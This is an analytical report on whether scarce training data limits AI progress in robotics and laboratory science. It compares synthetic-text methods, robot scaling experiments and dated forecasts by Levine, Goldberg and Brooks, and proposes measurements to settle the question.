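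Developers can also tie each generated text to a human document. Yu and Xiong (2026) tested this in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* by giving small models only a tenth of the text that suited their size. A model with 400 million parameters got 0.8 billion tokens instead of 8 billion. Another model rewrote the documents, either in different words or in a new form, such as turning a sentence about the origin of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, into a question and answer.

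Yu and Xiong trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good prose, faithfulness to the source, and text that taught the smaller model something it hadn't yet learned. They measured the benefit as the amount of fresh human text that would have produced the same test scores in a single pass. By this measure, rewriting was equivalent to 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as simple repetition. With rewriting, models with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters even did better than models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh text.

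However, the rewriting model had already trained on far more text than the experiment allowed. The reward for faithfulness limits how much outside knowledge the model can add, but probably doesn't keep all of it out. A developer that has already used all the available text can't find a rewriting model trained on ten times more. The models in the study were also tiny compared with leading ones.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), which presents the method DatologyAI sells, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the company's rewritten text beat strong 8-billion-parameter models. It also warns that simpler ways of generating text can bring little benefit or even do harm.

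Repetition can go further than researchers once thought if the scarce text is only part of the mixture. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, many of them with a small amount of German text among plentiful English. The models could use the German text 15 to 20 times before it stopped helping, compared with about four times when a model repeats everything it reads. Fresh English kept the models from simply memorising the German. The team describes the value of D scarce tokens after r passes as

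D × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

where r₁ is a fitted constant that sets the limit. If r₁ were 5, four passes would be worth 3.3 times the original text and 20 passes 5.9 times, and no number of passes could be worth more than six. Robot training uses a similar mixture when it combines a few hours of robot recordings with many hours of human video, though the study covered only text.

None of these methods would postpone the shortage for long if training sets went back to growing at their old rate. Making the stock of text five times more useful would delay the shortage by 1.2 years at 3.7-fold annual growth and 1.8 years at 2.4-fold. The methods matter more if developers stop enlarging their training sets, as those who publish their figures seem to have done.

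### Equal terms for the next example

One view is that running out of text puts every field in the same position, because a language company that wants more data would have to pay for it or generate it, as a robotics company does. The cost of new human writing supports this. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. That is more than the highest estimate, $125 billion, for recording Goldberg's 877 million hours on robots at Chinese prices.

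Writing is also slow. At 40 words a minute, writing the 15 trillion tokens of a typical training set would take 4.7 billion hours, more than five times Goldberg's total.

Equal costs for new data wouldn't remove language's existing lead, because language companies keep the old text and robotics companies have only what they have collected. Jang's figures put the gap between a hundredfold and a thousandfold if video of people counts in full. If the amount of text stopped growing and physical recordings doubled every year, closing that gap would take about seven to ten years.

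### Models that write and judge their own examples

The opposing view is that language keeps its lead because a model trained on existing text can help produce more. In Yu and Xiong's system, language models wrote new text, graded its quality and checked it against the source. The faithfulness checker agreed with its reference labels 95 percent of the time. Mathematics and code can be checked even more reliably. The capability index rose while published training sets hardly grew, which fits this view, but extra compute and better methods could also explain much of the improvement.

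A robot model can generate a way to pick up a wet glass, but testing it requires a real glass or an accurate simulator. This disadvantage is smaller for tasks that simulators handle well, such as walking. Robotics companies can also use language models to plan jobs and label recordings, so robots get some of the benefit of the stock of text.

The view is weakest where a model needs facts that nobody has written down. Rewriting a document can help a model learn more from it, but can't add observations its author never made. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from the real world, including from experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it. Language models would then need the same slow measurements as laboratory science.

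I think this second view fits the evidence from 2025 and 2026 better than the first, at least for work where people or programs can check the result.

 

### Where the money goes

A shortage of text could also help physical fields indirectly, by making other kinds of data more valuable. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories have spent far more on compute than on data, and expects this to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck.

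That reversal hadn't happened by mid-2026. *The Epoch Brief* projects that the largest cloud companies will put $770 billion into capital spending in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, mostly for computing. Investors' record spending on humanoid robots is less than a sixtieth of the 2026 figure. There is also no evidence that a shortage of text caused the robot boom. Developers can move money from web text to licensed documents, expert-written answers or practice problems for reinforcement learning, none of which helps robots.

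There are better signs of a shift in what language companies train on. The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video* reports that Tong and colleagues see unlabelled video as a large untapped source now that good text is running short. If language companies learn to use video well, robotics companies could build on the resulting models. Vedder claims that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on first-person video and teleoperation recordings. If so, this would be an early example of the shift, although OpenAI may have added the recordings so that the model could control robots, whether or not it was short of text.

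## When each view expects robots and AI scientists to arrive

Whether physical fields can catch up with language will largely decide when machines can do physical and scientific work. Several people in the debate have given dates, which are closer together than the arguments about data would suggest. But some count robots as having arrived when one can fold shirts in a laundromat with a person on call, and others only when one can run a household alone for months.

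### First jobs soon, households around 2030

In September 2025, Levine told Patel that he cares less about when robots will be finished than about when they will start improving through work. He hoped to see useful robots within one or two years, though he said this was hard to predict. He would count a robot as useful if people could rely on it to do something they wanted done.

Levine imagined telling a household robot to have dinner ready at six, do the laundry on Saturdays and ask every Monday what to buy. It would then follow those instructions for six months or a year. When Patel pressed him for a date, Levine gave a median of five years, or 2030, without a range. He thought the remaining work was mostly combining known ideas, and that the estimate assumed a little luck.

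Patel inferred that such a robot could also do most blue-collar work, but Levine didn't agree to that. He wouldn't estimate what share of physical work robots could do in five years, and he expected a person and a robot together to do better than either alone. His 2030 forecast is therefore much more about what a robot will be able to do than about how many jobs robots will take over.

These dates depend on robots collecting their own data at work, so nobody has to close Goldberg's gap first. In May 2026, Levine told Heater that collecting real-world data is no harder than building a house or a bridge. He said it looks impossible to academic researchers because it takes money and work they don't enjoy. Once a million robots are at work, he said, the problem will be deciding which recordings to throw away.

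Levine told Peterman in 2026 that the loop might start "now or next year" in predictable workplaces, though each recording there would teach the robot less. Homes would take a few more years, "probably not like a decade", because a robot there has to be safer and more capable before anyone will use it. It would then learn faster, because homes vary. These dates are consistent with his earlier median but also allow for the early 2030s.

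Levine also gave a reason to distrust any precise date, including his own. He compared robotics with language models at the time of GPT-2, which could write a coherent story about unicorns but solved few real problems. Researchers could already see then that language models improved with scale. He said roboticists are still working out what to scale, so they have no steady trend to extrapolate.

Levine's forecast for first jobs has barely come true. In a Physical Intelligence post from February 2026, five months after the forecast, a partner company reported that its robots were folding laundry for customers in laundromats and homes. However, remote workers still step in when Weave's laundry robots get stuck. Levine's test was also easy to pass, since Ambi's parcel sorters had been doing paid work for years before he proposed it. The difference is that a general model now does such work.

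The household robot is much further off. Levine told Peterman about a robot that made espresso drinks for 13 hours. It spilled coffee grounds and wiped them up, but a person gave it a new instruction about every five minutes, including when to clean the machine. To work for six months on one instruction, a robot would have to go about 50,000 times as long without a new one. Levine said his team was working on automating the instructions.

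The robots also make errors of judgement. One that couldn't open a drawer put the kitchen utensils in a nearby oven instead. Another dropped a clean plate on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it. Levine thinks the main difficulty is shifting from movement to this kind of common sense, where roboticists can make more use of language models. If he is right, existing text will help robots most in the later stages, after they have learned to move from recordings.

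### Certain, but not soon

Goldberg gives no date for general-purpose robots, and he did not mean his figure of 100,000 years as one. In a November 2025 interview, *Ken Goldberg* (Heater, 2025), he gave the calculation that his editorial left out, comparing about 1.2 billion hours of reading, at two hours per book, with Physical Intelligence's 10,000 hours of recordings.

His actual forecast is more modest. He told Heater he was certain humanoids would come, but dismissed the idea that they would arrive within a year or two. The podcast's summary adds that personal use of humanoids "may remain decades away", which may be more definite than Goldberg intended.

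Goldberg expects robots to progress from moving things to making them, and then to maintaining things and caring for people. The order depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A warehouse can tolerate a robot that drops several percent of its parcels, because workers pick them up at the end of the day. In a chip factory, one dropped silicon wafer may cost tens of thousands of dollars. At home, a robot might spill hot soup on someone, or hurt a person with dementia who can't call for help. Even with plentiful data, he would expect household robots to come last.

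In his Goldberg editorial, he also wrote that researchers don't expect to recover precise finger and object movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. That may be right, but it matters less now because EgoScale trained on rough estimates of hand movements, and its robots still improved as the hours of video increased.

Levine's dates don't contradict this, since his median for a household robot falls about three years after the period Goldberg ruled out. They differ mainly in that Levine gives a date, while Goldberg says "eventually," which would fit 2030 or 2060 equally well.

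### A public scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the robot maker who thinks video lacks the touch data robots need to learn dexterity, published predictions with dates on 1 January 2018 and scores them every year. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews five newer predictions for the decade to 2036. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though Brooks allows that it may improve markedly in that time. Another is that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical system. He is confident that, at least for the next ten years, companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. He is less sure of his further argument that learning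 may be the wrong approach altogether.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (summer 2026), Brooks declared two of his predictions correct about 18 months early. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and no robot would carry a parcel from a van into a house. Brooks reports that nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of the care tasks, so he is very likely right about both predictions.

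But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the technology arrives before the predicted date. A forecaster who always chose dates far too soon would get a perfect score. Brooks partly concedes this when he calls his 2018 self "way too optimistic" about care robots and says they are much further away.

His prediction about dexterous robot hands is easier to prove wrong because it gives both an earliest and a latest date. He expects them to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, though he added "I hope!" to the later date. He expects a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, to go on sale no earlier than 2030 as an expensive product and no earlier than 2035 as an affordable one.

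By the summer of 2026, Brooks had seen no laboratory demonstration of the home robot in his prediction. Levine told Patel in 2025 that his company's robot could go into an unfamiliar home and try to clean the kitchen. But that robot has a wheeled base, so it couldn't climb the steps that Brooks's prediction includes.

If an expensive household robot went on sale in 2031, Brooks's earliest date and Levine's median would both look reasonable. They disagree more about dexterity. Levine expects a robot to cook and clean within a few years, while Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human hands for at least a decade. Both could be right if household work needs less dexterity than people have. Robots have folded laundry with simple grippers, which suggests that some chores do need less, but helping someone out of the bath probably takes as much dexterity as a person has.

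### The self-driving yardstick

The robotics engineer whom Goldman Sachs interviewed in October 2026, who suggested that robots need 10 million hours of data, also compared robots with self-driving cars. According to ANI's account of the bank's report, general-purpose robots are at the stage that self-driving had reached before 2015, or around 2017 to 2018, and are expected to progress two to four times as fast as the cars did.

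ANI gives no arrival date, but the comparison with self-driving cars implies one. The table assumes the endpoint is self-driving as it was in 2026. According to Brooks, Waymo, Google's robot-taxi company, served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to double that number in 2026. The table divides the time cars took to reach the 2026 level by two and by four, then counts forward from October 2026.

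| Robots are now where cars were in | Time the cars took to reach 2026 | At twice the speed | At four times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11 years | Early 2032 | Mid-2029 |
| 2018 | 8 years | Late 2030 | Late 2028 |

Levine's date of 2030 falls in the middle of this range. The agreement is weak evidence, because the engineer may have been influenced by the same optimism in the field.

Systems at the finishing line still need a good deal of human help. Brooks counts three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A robot that reached this stage by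 2032 would work in some cities with people on call, much like Weave's laundry robots but on a larger scale.

Patel compared robots with self-driving cars. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and the first impressive demonstrations came many years before a public service, so a convincing household robot in 2030 might need another ten years to become reliable. Levine replied that the cars of 2009 had poor software for recognising their surroundings. Engineers could make it work for a demonstration but not on unfamiliar streets, whereas robots now start with models that handle new scenes much better. The bank's report gives a similar reason for its faster pace, but it also notes that a car needs only steering, acceleration and braking, while a robot has dozens of moving joints and must control its contact with whatever it touches.

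### What the companies promise

Companies that sell robots have made the boldest forecasts. Brooks cites the unnamed chief executive of a humanoid robot company as saying that humanoids will be in 10 percent of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots.

Data is only one obstacle to this, because somebody also has to build the robots. Brooks considers SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket an exceptional case of growth in a complex technology, with total launches rising 38 percent a year for eight years. Even if American homes had 100,000 humanoids at the end of 2026, which is surely far too many, growth of 38 percent a year would bring the number to only about 360,000 by the end of 2030. Reaching 13 million would take 15 years. Robots could spread faster than rockets, but reaching 13 million by the end of 2030 would require the number to more than triple every year.

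Others in the business are more cautious. Brooks quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave, said that humanoids are "not yet well defined products". He compared them to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that failed in the 1990s. Weave's robots helped Levine's first forecast come true, so Dogrusoz has no obvious reason to belittle the field. However, a rival type of robot may suit his company better.

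Andrei Danescu, chief executive of the warehouse-data company Dexory, gave Lichtenberg a stricter test than Levine's. He would judge a robot after it had worked in a hundred locations for a year or two. Ambi's 80 parcel sorters come close to meeting that test. The laundry robots that run on general models are probably still too few and too new to meet it.

### AI scientists with and without a laboratory

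Forecasts about AI scientists depend heavily on whether the science needs a laboratory. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, where a model can write the code for an experiment, run it and read the result. The experiments can still be slow, since the largest training runs take weeks or months, but a shortage of robot data won't delay them.

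The target is a company's goal for its own product, so it is weak evidence that the company will succeed. Progress in mathematics beat forecasts in 2026, which shows that this can happen where computers check the results. But researchers also have to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing, which is harder than checking a proof.

The best-known forecast for laboratory science is still Dario Amodei's, that AI will speed up biology tenfold. The forecast covers the five to ten years after very powerful AI first exists, so it has no fixed starting date. He assumes that AI will find better experiments and quicker ways to run them, not that biology already has enough data.

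The early laboratory results from GPT-5 and Robin took only months because they needed no trials in patients. They therefore don't test a claim of that size.

Forecasts for laboratories also depend on forecasts for robots. Much laboratory work consists of opening tubes, handling tissue and fixing equipment. If Brooks is right about hands, people will still be doing this work in 2036, even if an AI system plans every step. If Levine is right, laboratories should get useful robots before homes do, because laboratories are tidier, more predictable and staffed by trained people.

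Surveys about general AI can mislead about when robots will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a definition of general AI that covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. AI could meet that definition even if robots could not do physical work such as plumbing.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Claim | Date | Assumption about data | Position in December 2026 |
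|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | Robots do useful work for customers | 2026–2027 | A narrow first job needs little data | Happened on a small scale, with people on call |
| Levine | A robot runs a household | 2030 (median) | Working robots collect most of it | Not due; people still direct long tasks |
| Goldberg | Humanoids arrive | Certain, but not by late 2027 | Robots may need as much as chatbots, or more | On course |
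| Brooks | Robots care for the elderly or deliver parcels indoors | Not before 2028 | Not the main obstacle | Almost certainly right |
| Brooks | Robot dexterity stays far below human | Beyond 2036 | Companies collect the wrong kind | Open; robots have improved at simple jobs |
| Goldman Sachs's engineer | Robots progress two to four times as fast as self-driving cars | About 2028–2032, by the calculation above | 10 million hours, including force and touch | Too early to tell |
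| Unnamed humanoid executive | Humanoids in 10 percent of US homes | 2030 | None given | Far behind |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Experiments run as code | Not due |
| Amodei | 50–100 years of biology in five to ten | Starts with very powerful AI | Better and faster experiments | No test yet |

Goldberg and Levine differ mostly in how they think about data. Goldberg thinks of recordings as hours that somebody has to work through one at a time, while Levine thinks of them as an ordinary industrial expense that falls once robots pay for themselves. Whether customers hire robots will settle this. Brooks disagrees with both about which kind of data to collect, so spending more on the same kind can't settle that dispute.

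Some of Brooks's other objections would remain even if data were plentiful. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. He estimates that the danger rises roughly with the cube of a robot's weight, so a robot half as heavy would be about an eighth as dangerous, but it would be too weak to hold up an elderly person. He also says humanoid batteries last minutes, not hours. These problems apply to machines with legs. Levine's forecasts don't depend on legs, which is one reason he can be optimistic about robots while Brooks is pessimistic about humanoids.

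Levine told Peterman that if robots don't arrive within ten years, the most likely reason will be reliability. Someone using a chatbot can rephrase a question until the answer is good enough, but a robot is most valuable when nobody is watching it. A household robot that did 50 chores a day at 99 percent reliability, the level GEN-1 reached on its best tasks, would fail about once every two days. Practice on the job would reduce the failures, so this is partly a data problem. But Levine also thinks the training methods need further invention, which more recordings won't provide.

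Once robots work, cost affects how quickly they spread. The bank's report says developers still have to fit the abilities of large models into models small enough to run on a robot and fast enough to catch something that slips. Goldberg points out that fast, powerful robots are expensive to install because they need fences or light barriers to protect people, while the safer kind move slowly. Brooks allows at least five years between the first expensive home robot and an affordable one. If Levine's household robot arrived in 2030, that would mean most families couldn't afford one until 2035 or later.

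## Measurements that would show whether physical data is the bottleneck

Most forecasts about robots and AI scientists can't be checked for years, but some measurements could show sooner whether a shortage of data is limiting progress in physical fields.

### What a shortage of data looks like

If data is the bottleneck, success rates should rise steadily when a developer adds data and keeps the robot and the model size the same. Adding compute alone, by training a model for longer or making it larger, should help much less.

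*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* varied pretraining data and model size separately, testing robots on four tasks, including storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in places they had never seen. The robots succeeded 26 percent of the time without any pretraining on movements, 53 percent after about 2,500 hours of gripper recordings, and 75 percent after 20,000. Beyond the first 2,500 hours, each doubling added about 7 percentage points. With the data fixed at 20,000 hours, success was 61 percent with 2.6 billion parameters, 75 percent with 5.1 billion and 79 percent with 10.5 billion, so the two doublings of model size added 14 points and then 4. Xiaomi had called data the main bottleneck based on prediction errors, but model size affected success rates about as much.

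Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, found stronger signs of a data shortage. They pretrained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of first-person video, trained them further on robot demonstrations, and tested them on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. Models pretrained on little video soon stopped improving, and further training sometimes made them worse in unfamiliar scenes. With more video, success against new backgrounds rose from 49.1 to 73.2 percent. However, the models pretrained on more video also got more compute, with up to 16 times as many examples in each training step.

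The team then kept 14,600 hours of robot recordings fixed and added 45,900 hours of human video. The success rate on 20 tasks with physical robots rose from 20.0 to 30.5 percent, with no task-specific training.

### What can distort the test

A hardware limit can make it look as if more data wouldn't help. In November 2026 Nvidia presented GR00T 2, a robot model trained mostly on video of people. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that the model doesn't process touch and sometimes misses a screw that is only half turned. If more video didn't fix this, the cause might be the missing sense of touch. Hardware can also make data look more useful than it is. If a company doubles its recordings and fits better grippers at the same time, any improvement may come from the grippers.

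Poor variety has a similar effect, because repetitive footage adds little even when robots badly need other kinds of data. Ma and colleagues compared two kinds of collection. One covered the same 2,288 tasks at every size, while the other started with 62 tasks at 100 hours and became more varied as it grew. Against new backgrounds, each tenfold increase in hours added 4.7 points more with the second kind than with the first. A steep curve can therefore overstate the value of hours alone if variety grew with them.

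The choice of test also matters, because testing only in scenes like those in the robot demonstrations would suggest that more video doesn't help. In such scenes, the models Ma and colleagues trained succeeded 87 to 89 percent of the time, whether they had seen 100 hours of video or 50,000.

The way developers label video can affect whether adding more of it helps. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) kept its robot data fixed and added up to 5,000 hours of human video. When the labels came from estimated hand movements, success on three real tasks rose from 55 percent to 75 percent at 3,000 hours, then fell back to 55 percent at 5,000. With the same hours of video, success reached 85 percent when the team used its own software to infer movements from changes in the video. A curve that flattens may therefore reflect bad labels.

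Adding too much of one kind of data can also hurt performance. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), this happened in an earlier project, DexWild, when human recordings outnumbered robot recordings by too much.

Finally, better methods can substitute for more data. With 100 hours of video, Ma and colleagues raised the success rate against new backgrounds from 25.2 to 49.1 percent by letting the model use its predictions of future video and by changing how it represented positions. The curve fitted to the earlier design implies that the same gain would have required about 30 times as much video.

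### Seven measurements

Few people on either side have given numbers for 2028, so the expectations in the table are inferences from their arguments. An asterisk marks a threshold proposed here without a source. A result between the two thresholds in a row wouldn't settle the question.

| Measurement | Latest reading | Scarcity view expects by 2028 | Optimists expect by 2028 | Would count against the scarcity view | Would count against the optimists |
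|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance with ten times today's data | Average score of 53% after a million hours of human video, up from 45% after 100,000 | Gains shrink, because video lacks force and exact movement | Gains continue at 10 million hours | A gain of 8 points or more, spread over most tasks* | A gain of under 3 points* |
| Robot data needed per new task | About 1 hour for 99% on GEN-1's best tasks; under 10 hours for 75% on Xiaomi's | Many hours for tasks the developer didn't choose | An hour or less for most tasks | An average of 95% with 1 hour each, on 50 tasks chosen by outsiders* | An average below 75% with 10 hours each* |
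| Success in unseen homes and workplaces | 75% in Xiaomi's own tests | Outsiders get much lower figures than developers | Outsiders get similar figures | 90% in 100 places, measured by outsiders* | Below 50%* |
| Handling skills learned in simulation alone | 79% on solid objects | Cloth, food and tight fits remain unreliable | Simulation handles these too | 95% on each, over 300 attempts* | Below 50% on each* |
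| Price and yearly volume of interaction data | $71–100 for a prepared hour of video in China; one customer wants 7.3 million hours processed a year | Price holds, because each hour takes an hour of work | Price falls and volume doubles each year | Under $20 an hour, and one buyer using 30 million hours a year* | Still over $70 an hour, and no buyer above 10 million* |
| Result from a database built for training | Cell models rarely beat simple methods | Still little better than simple methods | A clear win, as with protein structure | Half the error of the best simple method, on unpublished experiments* | No consistent win after ten times as many different experiments* |
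| Physical experiments per confirmed result | About 36,000 recipes for a 40% cheaper protein | Still many thousands | Far fewer, because models choose better | A similar gain from 3,600 experiments* | No gain from fewer than 18,000* |

### Reading the robot results

Dyna Robotics has the longest scaling curve. It pretrained versions of a model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video, then trained each one further for 14 robot tasks. Their average scores were 20, 28, 45 and 53 percent respectively, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* in the newsletter topicqueue.

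One task produced most of the final gain, so progress was less steady than it looks. The robot never turned a lockbox key with up to 100,000 hours of pretraining, but did so 90 percent of the time with a million. If all 14 tasks count equally, that task alone contributed about 6 of the last 8 points, and the other 13 improved by only about 2 points on average. Optimists can reply that they expect scale to produce sudden successes. A test at 10 million hours should report every task, so that readers can tell a broad improvement from one or two breakthroughs.

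Robots may remain unreliable even if their performance keeps improving with more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that on three tasks, including inserting a peg, failures fell as a power law in the amount of data, and that the data needed grew with the precision required. If ten times as much data halved the failures, going from 80 to 99 percent success would take about 20,000 times as much data, because failures would have to fall twentyfold. Robots would probably reach that level sooner by practising the job.

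The amount of robot data needed per task is already falling fast in companies' own tests. GR00T 2 succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at 50 tasks with no demonstrations, 71 percent with one demonstration per task and 95 percent with five, which took less than three minutes to record. But Infobae notes that Nvidia chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80 percent after five demonstrations, so the 95 percent shows how well the model does on tasks that suit it.

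A fair count also has to include robot data shared across tasks. Nvidia pretrained GR00T 2 on 23,500 hours of teleoperation and 402,730 hours of human video. Human video seems to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video did better in unfamiliar scenes with 25 demonstrations per task than a 500-hour model did with 50.

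Success in unfamiliar places is the measurement closest to what customers want, and the one that most needs outside testing. Dyna Robotics says its newest model met quality standards 87 percent of the time at a customer's site without training there, compared with 46 percent for its previous model. Xiaomi's 75 percent is also self-reported. The same Xiaomi model succeeded only 13.9 percent of the time on the RoboDojo benchmark, whose simulated tasks include precise work and long sequences of steps. Both Xiaomi figures can be right because the tests cover different tasks, but a developer can choose which one to advertise.

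Independent testers also need to set the test procedure in advance. Topicqueue describes an independent test of LeWorldModel, a small model that plans by predicting what will happen next. The same trained model scored 84 percent under one of its developers' two published procedures and 14 percent under the other. It scored 8 percent when the tester changed how the goal was set.

The simulators' physics is the weakest point for skills learned in simulation. Topicqueue also reports on GAUGE, which compared three widely used physics simulators with measured movements in 14 kinds of task. No simulator was accurate in all 14, and the largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), written for Nvidia, says simulation now helps robots learn to align gears and connect cables. Counting the successes of robots trained in simulation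 separately for cables, cloth and soft objects would show whether the simulators' errors matter in practice.

*Zeva-Ego* (2026) offers a rare comparison of first-person video and robot demonstrations, on the same simulated tasks that Ma and colleagues used. Further training Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on 10,000 hours of video raised its success rate from 63.8 to 75.3 percent, and training it instead on 2,000 hours of demonstrations raised it to 74.7 percent. The team concluded that four to five hours of video were worth about one hour of robot data.

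At that rate, replacing an hour of robot recordings with prepared Chinese video would cost roughly $280 to $500, while the hour of robot recordings costs $71 to $143. Video would be cheaper only if developers could prepare it for much less. But *HumanScale* (2026) found that training on human video led to lower prediction error than training on the same number of hours of robot data. The two results may differ because π0.5 had already been trained on robot data, or because one measured success and the other prediction error.

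### Reading the laboratory results

Cell biology is the best place to look for a database that produces a jump like AlphaFold's, because companies have already built large collections there for training. The number of different disturbances applied to the cells matters more than the number of cells. A test of models trained on these collections should use unpublished results, as the CASP competition did for proteins. AlphaFold 2's error at CASP was about a third of the next best method's, so halving the error of the best simple method is a less demanding target.

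If more RNA data did not improve predictions, the result would be hard to interpret, because RNA counts may leave out too much for any amount of them to help. Researchers could check by adding other measurements, such as protein levels, for the same disturbances. If those improved predictions, the problem would be the kind of data.

The number of experiments per confirmed result also needs a baseline, because some problems are easier than others. GPT-5 needed about 18,000 recipes to beat the earlier best protein result, but that number alone doesn't show how many recipes the model saved. To find out, a laboratory could give a standard statistical search program the same problem and the same number of experiments. If a language model reached the same result with a tenth of the experiments, better thinking would be replacing physical work. A result should count as confirmed only if a second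 laboratory has repeated it, and the number of experiments should include those from failed projects.

### Who can see the results

Anyone can follow the public benchmarks and the published cell data. Outsiders can also check part of the robot scaling curve, because Ma and colleagues released their code, trained models and 50,000 hours of video. Most of the other evidence is private. Topicqueue notes that Dyna has released no model, code or data, although 27 of the 39 robot tasks in one of its tests come from a public dataset. Another laboratory with enough video could try to reproduce the results on those 27 tasks.

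Only companies know how many tasks they tried before choosing which to report. Buyers and sellers know the real price of data, and journalists learn some of it. Customers see how often robots fail at work, and could publish how often a person had to step in per 1,000 jobs without revealing anything about the model. In laboratories, only the people running a project know how many experiments failed, unless they register the project beforehand.

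Nvidia planned to release GR00T 2 in December 2026, along with the method for moving skills from one robot to another. It has already published 100,000 hours of the video. If outsiders choose 50 new tasks and record five demonstrations of each, they can find out how much of the 95 percent came from Nvidia's choice of tasks.
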